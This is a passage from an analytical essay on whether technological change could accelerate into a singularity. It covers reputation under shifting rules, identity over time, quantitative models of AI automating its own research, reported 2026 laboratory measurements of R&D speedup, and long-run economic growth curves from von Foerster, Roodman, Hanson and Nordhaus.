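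A repeated bargain shows the mechanism. Two traders each gain 3 in a round when both keep their word, and 1 when neither does. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 5, but the partner never trusts the cheat again. Cheating therefore gains 2 once and costs 2 in every later round, so honesty pays as long as the traders expect at least one more round under the same rules. Suppose a change of rules wipes out all reputations, and let p be the chance that the rules survive from one round to the next. The expected number of later rounds is then

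p/(1 − p)

This is 9 when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 0.5. Cooperation can therefore survive a good deal of upheaval, and fails only when the rules are more likely than not to change between deals. It is more fragile when cheating gains more. If cheating gained 8, the traders would have to expect four more rounds, which means p would have to be at least 0.8.

In this model, p depends on the rate of change per deal, not per year. If technology speeds up dealing as much as it speeds up changes in the rules, p stays the same, and two programs that trade every second can build reputations in a minute. People cannot come to trust a doctor or a court that quickly, so the danger is greatest where human relationships stay slow while the world around them speeds up.

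Manheim wants more housing, energy and transport, and he accepts fast change of this kind because progress along one familiar line lets people keep relying on what they already know. He worries about technologies such as advanced AI, which may change many things at once.

The remaining premise is about what people value. In *Techno-Utopia and Human Values*, a response to Kurzweil, the Australian well-being researcher Richard Eckersley (2006) argued that health and happiness come mainly from close relationships and a sense of belonging, and that Kurzweil's future has almost nothing to do with either. In Eckersley's surveys, about three-quarters of young people thought science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature. But they were hardly rejecting progress, since he also reported that almost 70% in an earlier study saw science and technology as the best hope for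 meeting the challenges ahead.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, replied that much of modern technology serves this need. The telephone brought distant people together, and the internet creates communities based on "genuine common interests rather than the accident of geography". This is a fair answer to the charge that technology isolates people, but it does not show that a whole society keeps a common background. People who find their communities through shared interests may have less and less to say to their neighbours.

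The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling suggested another reply in a 2004 talk to the Long Now Foundation. He said that people living after a singularity would not feel "post" anything and would find most of their world banal. This is probably true of those who grow up there, since every generation takes its own surroundings for granted. The reply is less convincing for people who live through the change. Sterling also expected singularities to keep arriving on different schedules, in which case nearly everyone would live through one.

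### Forgetting as a brake

The brake argument is a prediction, so it could be true even if nobody minded the loss. Discoveries build on earlier ones that somebody has kept. Keeping them takes work, because people have to sort, teach and use knowledge as well as store it. If discovery speeds up and this work does not, a growing share of what people find out disappears before anyone can build on it, and the loss slows progress.

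*The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, by the philosopher Neil Levy, strongly supports the opening step. Levy argues that people owe their success as a species to cumulative culture, the ability to preserve what others have worked out and add to it. He infers that machines relying on processing power alone would be unlikely to outthink humanity.

Whether forgetting would stop an acceleration depends on how the losses grow. Suppose a society adds some percentage to its usable knowledge each year and also loses some of that knowledge. The table compares losses that stay at a fifth of the additions with losses that quadruple whenever the rate of discovery doubles.

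| Knowledge added each year | Net growth if losses stay at a fifth | Net growth if losses quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3.75% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 15% | 12% | 3.75% |
| 20% | 16% | 0% |

In the middle column, forgetting takes a share of progress, but faster discovery still brings faster growth. In the right-hand column, growth peaks at 5%, and beyond that point a society learns less as discovery speeds up. Like Benford's friction, forgetting works as a brake only if it grows faster than the force it opposes, and none of these sources shows that it does. Judge's account of documents competing for attention suggests a ceiling instead, because once people are absorbing all they can, further discoveries add nothing but need not take anything away.

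Some forgetting also helps. Judge quotes the observation that people adapt partly because old memories fade, since behaviour that was right ten years ago may be wrong now. Few engineers need to use a slide rule, so students can spend the hours they once spent learning it on other things.

Levy himself limits the argument, because he sees nothing to stop machines from having their own culture. They could pass on what they learn and build on it without waiting for people to catch up. He thinks such machines would still have a reason to value people, because groups reason better when their members think differently. Vinge also guessed that wise machines would keep people, but as a backup that can function without massive connectivity. Levy's reason is more useful for continuity, because people who had lost their own traditions and thought just as the machines did would add no diversity. The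 machines would therefore have a motive to keep human culture alive as well as human beings.

### Progress for whom

Santayana's remark that absolute change leaves "no being to improve" contains the identity argument. Progress has to be an improvement in something or for someone, and that thing or person has to survive the change. If the change is fast and complete enough to replace the people who began it, what follows may be splendid, but it is not progress for them.

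The older idea of progress took this condition for granted. Simon (2018) explains in *History Begins in the Future* that Enlightenment philosophers saw history as the development of a single subject, such as humanity, reason or freedom, which passed through stages but remained the same subject throughout. A singularity that breaks with everything before it has no such subject, so its advocates cannot simply borrow the word "progress" from the older idea.

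Kurzweil keeps the older story by counting the machine successors as human. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) argued that they are human because they derive entirely from human-machine civilisation and will be based at least partly on a model of the human brain. But descent alone is not enough. People descend from fish that lived nearly 400 million years ago, and nobody thinks the invention of writing was progress for the fish. Kurzweil's argument also requires the new minds to keep some of what people know and care about. Modelling them on the brain might achieve this, but an engineer could copy how a brain learns without copying anything a particular person has learned.

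Vinge hoped that knowledge of human roots would survive, but he also wanted a closer connection, in which people would become their own successors. In hoping for this, he accepted the identity argument's standard, but he gave no reason to expect that the successors would remember their human past.

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's 1998 discussion, rejected the standard itself. He admitted that changing familiar things beyond recognition, which he called "death forward", looks much like destroying them, even when every change is an improvement. He proposed thinking of oneself as a process rather than a fixed thing. In his view, a person or a civilisation can remain the same through constant change, as a river does while its water is replaced.

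But a process can end as well as change, so Chislenko still needs a way to tell the two apart. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished connectedness from continuity. Two stages of a life are connected if direct links such as memories and intentions join them. They are continuous if a chain of overlapping links joins them, even when no single memory spans the whole chain.

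A society can remain continuous over time while losing its direct connections to the past. Suppose each decade keeps 80% of the shared references of the decade before. Neighbouring decades always have most of their references in common, but after a century only 11% of the original ones survive. If the same turnover took a year instead of a decade, that loss would take only a decade. The process would be just as continuous, and Chislenko could still accept it. But people would live to see almost everything they had shared with others disappear, which in the slow case happens only after most of them have died. Anyone who cares about direct connections, as Parfit did, therefore has a reason to care about the speed of change.

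Very long lives might keep those connections. In his 2007 talk about futures without a singularity, Vinge called research on extending life one of the most important projects for humanity's safety. People who lived that long would have lived through the distant past themselves, and he compared them to the elders of early human tribes, who were perhaps 35 to 65. He had no idea what such "young old people" would be like, but he rejected the idea that they would deaden society.

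In a Wired interview, *Singular Visionary* (2010), he was less hopeful about very long lives. He said that living ten thousand years with a mind of human capacity would be "like playing a tape loop forever". Someone who wanted to use all that time would need a larger mind, and each witness would again have to ask whether the same person remained.

### What perfect records would change

Machines can store far more than people can remember and can help people use it. The essayist Venkatesh Rao thinks AI is better understood as "artificial time" than as artificial intelligence. A language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand years. By Rao's admittedly invented arithmetic, a 46-year-old who writes with its help has the experience of someone aged 1,046. On this view, AI connects people to more of the past than any library could, because a library still leaves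 them to do the reading.

Rao's other examples are less reassuring. He says the new systems discard the human past in ways that older institutions could not, and he cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than the versions that had learned from people. The program still had to retain its own experience, as Santayana's rule about retentiveness requires, but it did not need the tradition that human players had built up over more than two thousand years.

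If machines do the research and also keep and use the results, the brake argument fails for the research itself. It would still apply wherever people have to take part, because Judge's distinction between recording and learning holds even when the records are perfect. Members of a parliament, for example, would still have to understand a discovery before they could vote sensibly on it.

The harm argument also still holds, in a weaker form. A patient machine could explain the new world to anyone lost in it, and explain the old and the young to each other. That would replace some of the shared context that rapid change destroys. But if each person received a different explanation, fitted to what they already knew, people might all understand the world reasonably well and still have little in common with each other.

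Perfect records are least useful for answering the identity argument. Egyptian hieroglyphs survived on stone for about fourteen centuries when nobody could read them. Scholars can now read them and have recovered much of what they record, but that has not brought back the society that carved them.

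## Does research speed itself up once machines do it?

Good and Vinge assumed that a machine able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. Slow steps elsewhere in the economy could delay its effects, but the research itself could also fail to speed up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, smarter researchers may only keep up with the growing difficulty.

### The easiest improvements come first

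Robin Hanson raised this objection in the 1998 discussion of Vinge. He wrote that some people imagine a machine engineer that redesigns itself to be 1% smarter and therefore finishes the next 1% a little sooner. Suppose the first step takes a month and every later step is equally hard. Each step then takes 1/1.01 as long as the previous one, and infinitely many steps fit into 101 months. But if each step is also 1% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, so every step takes a month and growth is merely exponential. If each step is 2% harder, progress slows down.

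Hanson expected the growing difficulty of research to outweigh the speedup from machines, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so later years of study add less. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise did not accelerate. For decades, computers made chip engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips became harder to design.

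In all these cases, however, what improved contributed little to its own improvement. Schooling does not give students larger brains, and people still designed the chips, with computers helping with some tasks. Hanson's examples show that greater ability does not guarantee acceleration, but they cannot show what happens when machines do the research that improves them.

### Thorstad's case against the runaway

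The philosopher David Thorstad has made the fullest version of the argument. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind, and he gives five reasons:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Some advocates expect machines to surpass people by as much as people surpass mice.
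- Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once someone has caught the careless ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s it produced fewer than one.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process, inside an algorithm as in the wider economy.
- Physical resources run out. The best transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
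- Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The demand for extraordinary evidence sets a standard of proof for advocates, but it is not evidence about AI. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper asked what evidence, short of a singularity, would satisfy Thorstad.

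The argument that intelligence grows slowly depends on how intelligence is measured. Thorstad cites work showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. But the chess gains are measured in Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody knows which scale matches a machine's ability to do research.

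Thorstad also examines the two best-known philosophical arguments for the runaway. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, designed the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern would last. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

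In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the speed of improvement by dividing the design effort that goes into a machine by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets a hyperbola, with infinite intelligence after 18 months, by assuming instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He justifies this assumption with Moore's law, supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort.

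In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Thorstad cites, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Each researcher at the end of the period therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one at the beginning. Thorstad says that such diminishing returns come from the problem, not from who works on it, so machine researchers would face them too.

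He is right about that, but a runaway is still possible. Machine researchers would face harder problems as their number grew, but a runaway would follow if their number grew faster than the difficulty of the problems.

### A model of the race

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation to compare the two. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into it. Then

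dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that some of them duplicate each other's work. Now let machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many machine researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. With a constant c for the scale, the equation becomes

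dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

As in the earlier growth equations, any exponent above 1 leads to infinity, so the outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. Economists express this as the returns to research, r = λ/β, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles software quality. That more than doubles the number of machine researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

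Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1, that ratio is 0.87 when r = 1.2 and 1.15 when r = 0.8. The table also assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months, and it shows how many months pass before the software reaches a given quality.

| Quality compared with the start | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 32 times | 81 | 60 | 46 |
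| 1,024 times | 242 | 120 | 70 |
| About a million times | 1,211 | 240 | 87 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 93 |

The three cases look much alike for the first few years, but the millionfold improvement takes about seven years in one and a century in another.

Progress could still be abrupt with r below 1. The table leaves out any jump in speed when machines first take over research. If they made research ten times faster at once, the first doubling would take about five weeks. Even with r = 0.8, the software would improve a thousandfold in two years, although progress would slow after the initial jump.

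In this model, Bloom's figures give an r of about 5. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled every two years, went through about 21 doublings. So the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a technology with returns far above 1. Correcting only Bostrom's mistake about effort lowers the exponent in his growth equation from 2 to about 1.8, which still leads to infinity. Thorstad's case against a runaway in hardware therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than the number of transistors.

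An r of 5 overstates how much chip research would speed itself up. Bloom's measure of research effort includes equipment as well as thinking, and machines that took over only the thinking would not double the equipment.

### Why the infinity never arrives

Every calculation takes some energy and time, and no program can solve a hard problem without calculating. So at some point there is little left to improve, r falls below 1 and growth slows. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches such limits, though they are very unsure of the figure. In the example with r = 1.2, software would reach that level 11 days before the date when the formula gives infinity.

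Other delays would matter much sooner. The eleventh doubling in that example takes three months, about as long as developers now need to train a leading model, and later doublings would have to come faster. Developers can improve a model after its main training, and more efficient training takes less time, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far such methods can go.

The date at which a fitted curve reaches infinity has little value as a forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026, but population no longer follows that curve.

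### Current estimates of r

Estimates for AI software are mostly a little above 1, with ranges that extend well below it. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range excludes a slowdown. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's best guess is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, they call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

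Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if the Ho and Whitfill estimates still held after machines had taken over all the research. Those estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Training efficiency has recently doubled about every 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today. The same formula reaches infinity two months later, which is a good reason not to rely on its predictions near that point.

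The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large models far more than small ones. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of computers. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, which would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting people who published papers, which is a crude measure of the work involved.

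Another problem is that nobody has tested such models on a research workforce that grows a hundredfold in a few years. Economists have tested them only on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year.

### Three loops at different speeds

Software is only one way for AI to improve itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who work at the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops. Their estimates for each loop on its own are:

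| Loop | Work that machines take over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to produce new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold on Earth |

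The three authors put the chance of acceleration at 75% for the software and chip-technology loops together, and at 90% for all three loops. They call these numbers very rough, and the estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Davidson and colleagues are confident in the production loop because, if robots can build everything that robots and chip factories need, twice as many robots can build twice as much. That makes r at least 1 even without better robot designs, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. This loop is the most likely to run away, but it is also the slowest. If it is the only one that does, AI would improve at about its recent pace for years while companies built factories, and then improve extremely fast. Davidson and colleagues find this plausible and complain that few people have planned for it.

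Davidson and colleagues consider it very unlikely that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within days, because computing power is limited and training takes months. Even with very aggressive assumptions, a model they cite estimates that the transition would take months. Bostrom thought it might take minutes, hours or days, and Vinge once guessed less than 100 hours.

### Whether scarce computing power stops the software loop

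The model above assumes that more researchers always help. But AI researchers test their ideas by training AI systems, and the computers for those tests are scarce. A million machine researchers sharing the equipment of a thousand people might spend most of their time waiting for computer time.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power. They used wages, staff numbers and computing costs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, this time the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, the software loop could run away only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced, which Whitfill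 and Wu think fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ depended on how computing was measured. Using raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which suggests that computing can readily replace researchers. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had shifted their spending towards it. Using the number of experiments near the size of the best current models, σ was about zero, which suggests that computing can't replace researchers. Those models had grown so fast that the cost of a single experiment had risen faster than wages, and the companies had paid it anyway.

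In the second case, better software would not relieve the shortage. It would make each experiment more efficient, but it would also improve the leading models by the same proportion, and experiments have to keep up with those models.

The data don't show which of the two answers is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its main models, because they had that ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if this ratio changed, the second result could be badly wrong.

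A year later, Chan and colleagues still found the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and machine researchers might learn to do this better.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra models for security reasons. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to Astra training and experiments fell by 59% in a week, and that other models took up about 85% of what this freed. This suggests that computing power is scarce, since researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. How much that scarcity slows progress depends on whether those experiments were nearly as valuable as the restricted ones, which the episode does not show.

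### What the laboratories observe

AI already does a large share of the work. According to figures that Chan and colleagues quote, AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that it completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked.

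People still give the agents a good deal of direction. More than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because the tasks machines cannot do become the new bottlenecks.

Chan and colleagues also quote Google, which reports that its staff use AI to varying degrees in almost all coding, technical design and work on research ideas. This does not prove that research has become faster. If the problems are also getting harder, AI may contribute a great deal while progress continues only at its old pace, as Hanson said had happened with computers and chip design.

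The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, spent eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's index of model capability has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

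METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, AI has raised the pace from about 1.2 to 2 times its old level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which are the easiest tasks to train an AI on.

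Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Its public report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

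It is also unclear how faster workers translate into faster progress. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity boost it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that making people's work about five times faster would be enough. If METR is right about the doubling, Anthropic's estimate was probably too high, since a tenfold increase in that boost within seven months would be remarkable.

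Even a true doubling would not reveal r, because partial automation can produce a single jump to a faster pace whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. Researchers could distinguish the two values by checking whether the pace keeps rising once machines do nearly all the work, but no laboratory has reached that point.

### The measurement that would settle it

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is not enough. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence, partly because people are poor at judging their own speed-up. Randomised trials should give better evidence, but they are becoming hard to run. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR reported signs that newer AI tools speed programmers up, whereas those of early 2025 had slowed them down. But some programmers now expected so much from AI that they no longer wanted to do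 certain tasks without it, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

Company accounts would be more useful. Chan and colleagues want developers to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for machine researchers. Economists could then estimate both r and σ from more than 27 observations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes related indicators, such as capital's share of spending and how researchers spend their time.

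The most direct test of r would be to hold computing power and human staff constant and measure how long each successive doubling of software efficiency takes. In the earlier example, the second doubling takes 10.4 months if r is 1.2 and 13.8 months if it is 0.8, a gap that a careful laboratory could detect. But no company in a race will hold its computing power constant for two years.

One experiment would give some teams ten times as many machine researchers, others ten times as much computing power for experiments, and the rest neither. If the extra machine researchers added almost nothing, further speedup from machines improving their own software would require more chips, and any runaway acceleration would depend on factories that take years to build.

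## Do economic history, past technologies and recent AI show sharp breaks?

If machines start speeding up their own improvement, the change should eventually appear as a bend in some record that people already keep. The longest such records are of world population and output. Before Vinge or Kurzweil wrote about a singularity, scholars were projecting that these quantities would become infinite on a particular date. The date in the best-known projection passed in November 2026.

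### The curve that ended in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* in 1960. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. The three argued that people, by contrast, can communicate and act together against nature, so a larger population may be better at staying alive. In that case, the growth rate rises with population.

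They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity late in 2026. The population estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve, and the three put the date's uncertainty at plus or minus five and a half years. They calculated that Charlemagne would have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence he could have had, and Napoleon to within 30.

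They saw the danger as crowding rather than famine, because food production had always kept up. People would be "squeezed to death", according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*. On the day before doomsday the formula gives about 62 trillion people, each with roughly two square metres of land.

| Year | Population by the formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
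| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1995 | 5.8 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The real population stayed ahead of the formula for more than thirty years. Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, and population was still ahead in 1994, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. But its growth rate had already fallen behind by then. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 2% in the late 1970s and 53% in 2025. Real growth passed 2% a year in the 1960s, then began to fall, and is now below 1%. Population had built up such a lead that the total stayed ahead for nearly two decades after growth fell behind. Anyone looking for a break, upwards or downwards, should therefore watch growth rates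 as well as totals.

*End of the world in 2026?* suggests that the model went wrong by leaving out finite resources. That seems doubtful, since birth rates fell first in rich countries, where food was plentiful. More wealth had once led to more people, but it stopped doing so. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have a little over two today. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to bring families down to about that size, but most countries got there without one.

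### The same history in three shapes

Output can keep accelerating after population stops, so economists have asked whether it follows a similar curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, started from the equation behind the doomsday curve and added two terms:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s sets the scale, and δ is a steady gain or loss, such as wear on what people have built. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and the growth rate rises with output if B is positive. Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman puts B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

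The random shocks let him treat real history as one of many possible histories. In another, an epidemic might delay the wheel by a thousand years. Starting from the economy of 2019, half of the model's futures reach infinity by 2047, and the chance that one never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Other choices of data move the median date to between 2041 and 2060.

Roodman uses the model to challenge the usual forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, though he does not believe that output will become infinite. He points out that economic theory explains accelerating growth quite easily, whereas models of steady growth mostly just assume that growth is steady. In one variant of the model, production uses up natural resources, and output heads toward infinity but then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable, both upward and downward, than the last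 two centuries suggest.

On his graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a nearly straight line. If he is right, those revolutions were hardly breaks, and explosive growth this century would continue a long-running economic trend.

Recent growth is the main evidence against his model. The economy grew faster than the model predicts during the industrial revolution and has fallen further and further behind it since 1960. Without the shocks and δ, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left before the model reaches infinity. If that happens in 2047, the rate for 2026 is nearly 9%, about three times the world economy's actual rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, connects the slowdown with the fall in birth rates, which broke the loop between population and ideas in Michael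 Kremer's model. Machines that do the work of people would restore that loop, so the failure of the doomsday curve is weaker evidence against a future acceleration than it looks.

Robin Hanson found a different shape in much the same figures. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, each far faster than the last. In the version he prefers, there are three:

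| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The change from hunting to farming was sharp because the two competed for the same land and labour. Farming and industry helped each other, so the change to industry was gradual. Hanson estimates that it was only half complete in 2020.

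He forecasts how fast the next mode will double output from the size of past speedups. Farming doubled output about 240 times as fast as hunting had, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Hunting grew about 160 times as fast as animal brains had before it. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks, by each of these factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His six estimates of when such a mode might begin run from 1976 to 2120. Two had already passed when he wrote, and three fall between 2067 and 2075.

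Three ratios are very little to go on, and one of them compares brains with economies. Hanson tested the method using only the data up to 1900. A version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold. That version also had industry taking over around 2020, with growth speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but according to Roodman's figures output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

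In *Additive Growth* (2023), the economist Thomas Philippon finds that productivity rises by the same amount each year, rather than following a hyperbola or a series of exponentials, so percentage growth slowly declines. Productivity here means how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The yearly increase itself became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) adds that professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than the exponential one. On this account, breaks are real but rare, and each leads to faster linear growth rather than runaway growth.

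So the industrial revolution can be read as a ripple, a change of mode or a step up in slope, and the data are too poor to choose between these readings on fit alone. For the human population in about 750,000 BC, Hanson used a published figure of half a million, but Roodman checked the original calculation and found that its own inputs give nearly ten million. Hanson's exponentials also fit better than a simple hyperbola (an average error of under 2% against 10%), but they have more adjustable numbers, which nearly always improves a fit.

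In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that such disagreements come from beliefs about history more than from technical knowledge. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics". The two camps differ on whether a machine can be truly intelligent, how long a stretch of history predictions should be based on, and whether innovations or bottlenecks multiply faster. The result is a singularity if innovations multiply faster, stagnation if bottlenecks do, and steady growth if the two keep pace.

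Economic growth appears to accelerate when measured from 10,000 BCE, but in the United States it has been a steady 2% a year since 1870. Fisher and Severini give examples of wrong forecasts both from people who expected progress to accelerate and from people who expected it to level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, who champions S-curves, expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

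Their further claim that these questions have no scientific answer is too strong. Nobody can prove that history as a whole has one shape, but von Foerster's curve gave a definite prediction for the population growth rate, and twenty years of data refuted it.

### Nordhaus's tests

A more cautious approach is to work out what an economy would look like on its way to a singularity and check for the symptoms. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, did this for the United States, taking growth above 20% a year as the mark of a singularity. His reasoning was that if machines can replace workers easily and keep getting cheaper, their owners will receive a growing share of all income, until labour hardly limits output. Two of his six tests came out positive:

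| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines and other capital replace labour easily | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes |
| Official figures miss a growing amount of productivity | No |

Even the two positive trends were slow. Nordhaus extended them at their existing pace and found that a singularity would be about a century or more away.

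That last step is the weakest, because extending a trend at its existing pace assumes that it will not accelerate, which is the point in dispute. In one of Nordhaus's own simulations, growth exceeds ordinary rates only after about 70 years. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that he relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data. His results are good evidence that no explosion was under way when he wrote, but much weaker evidence about 2060.

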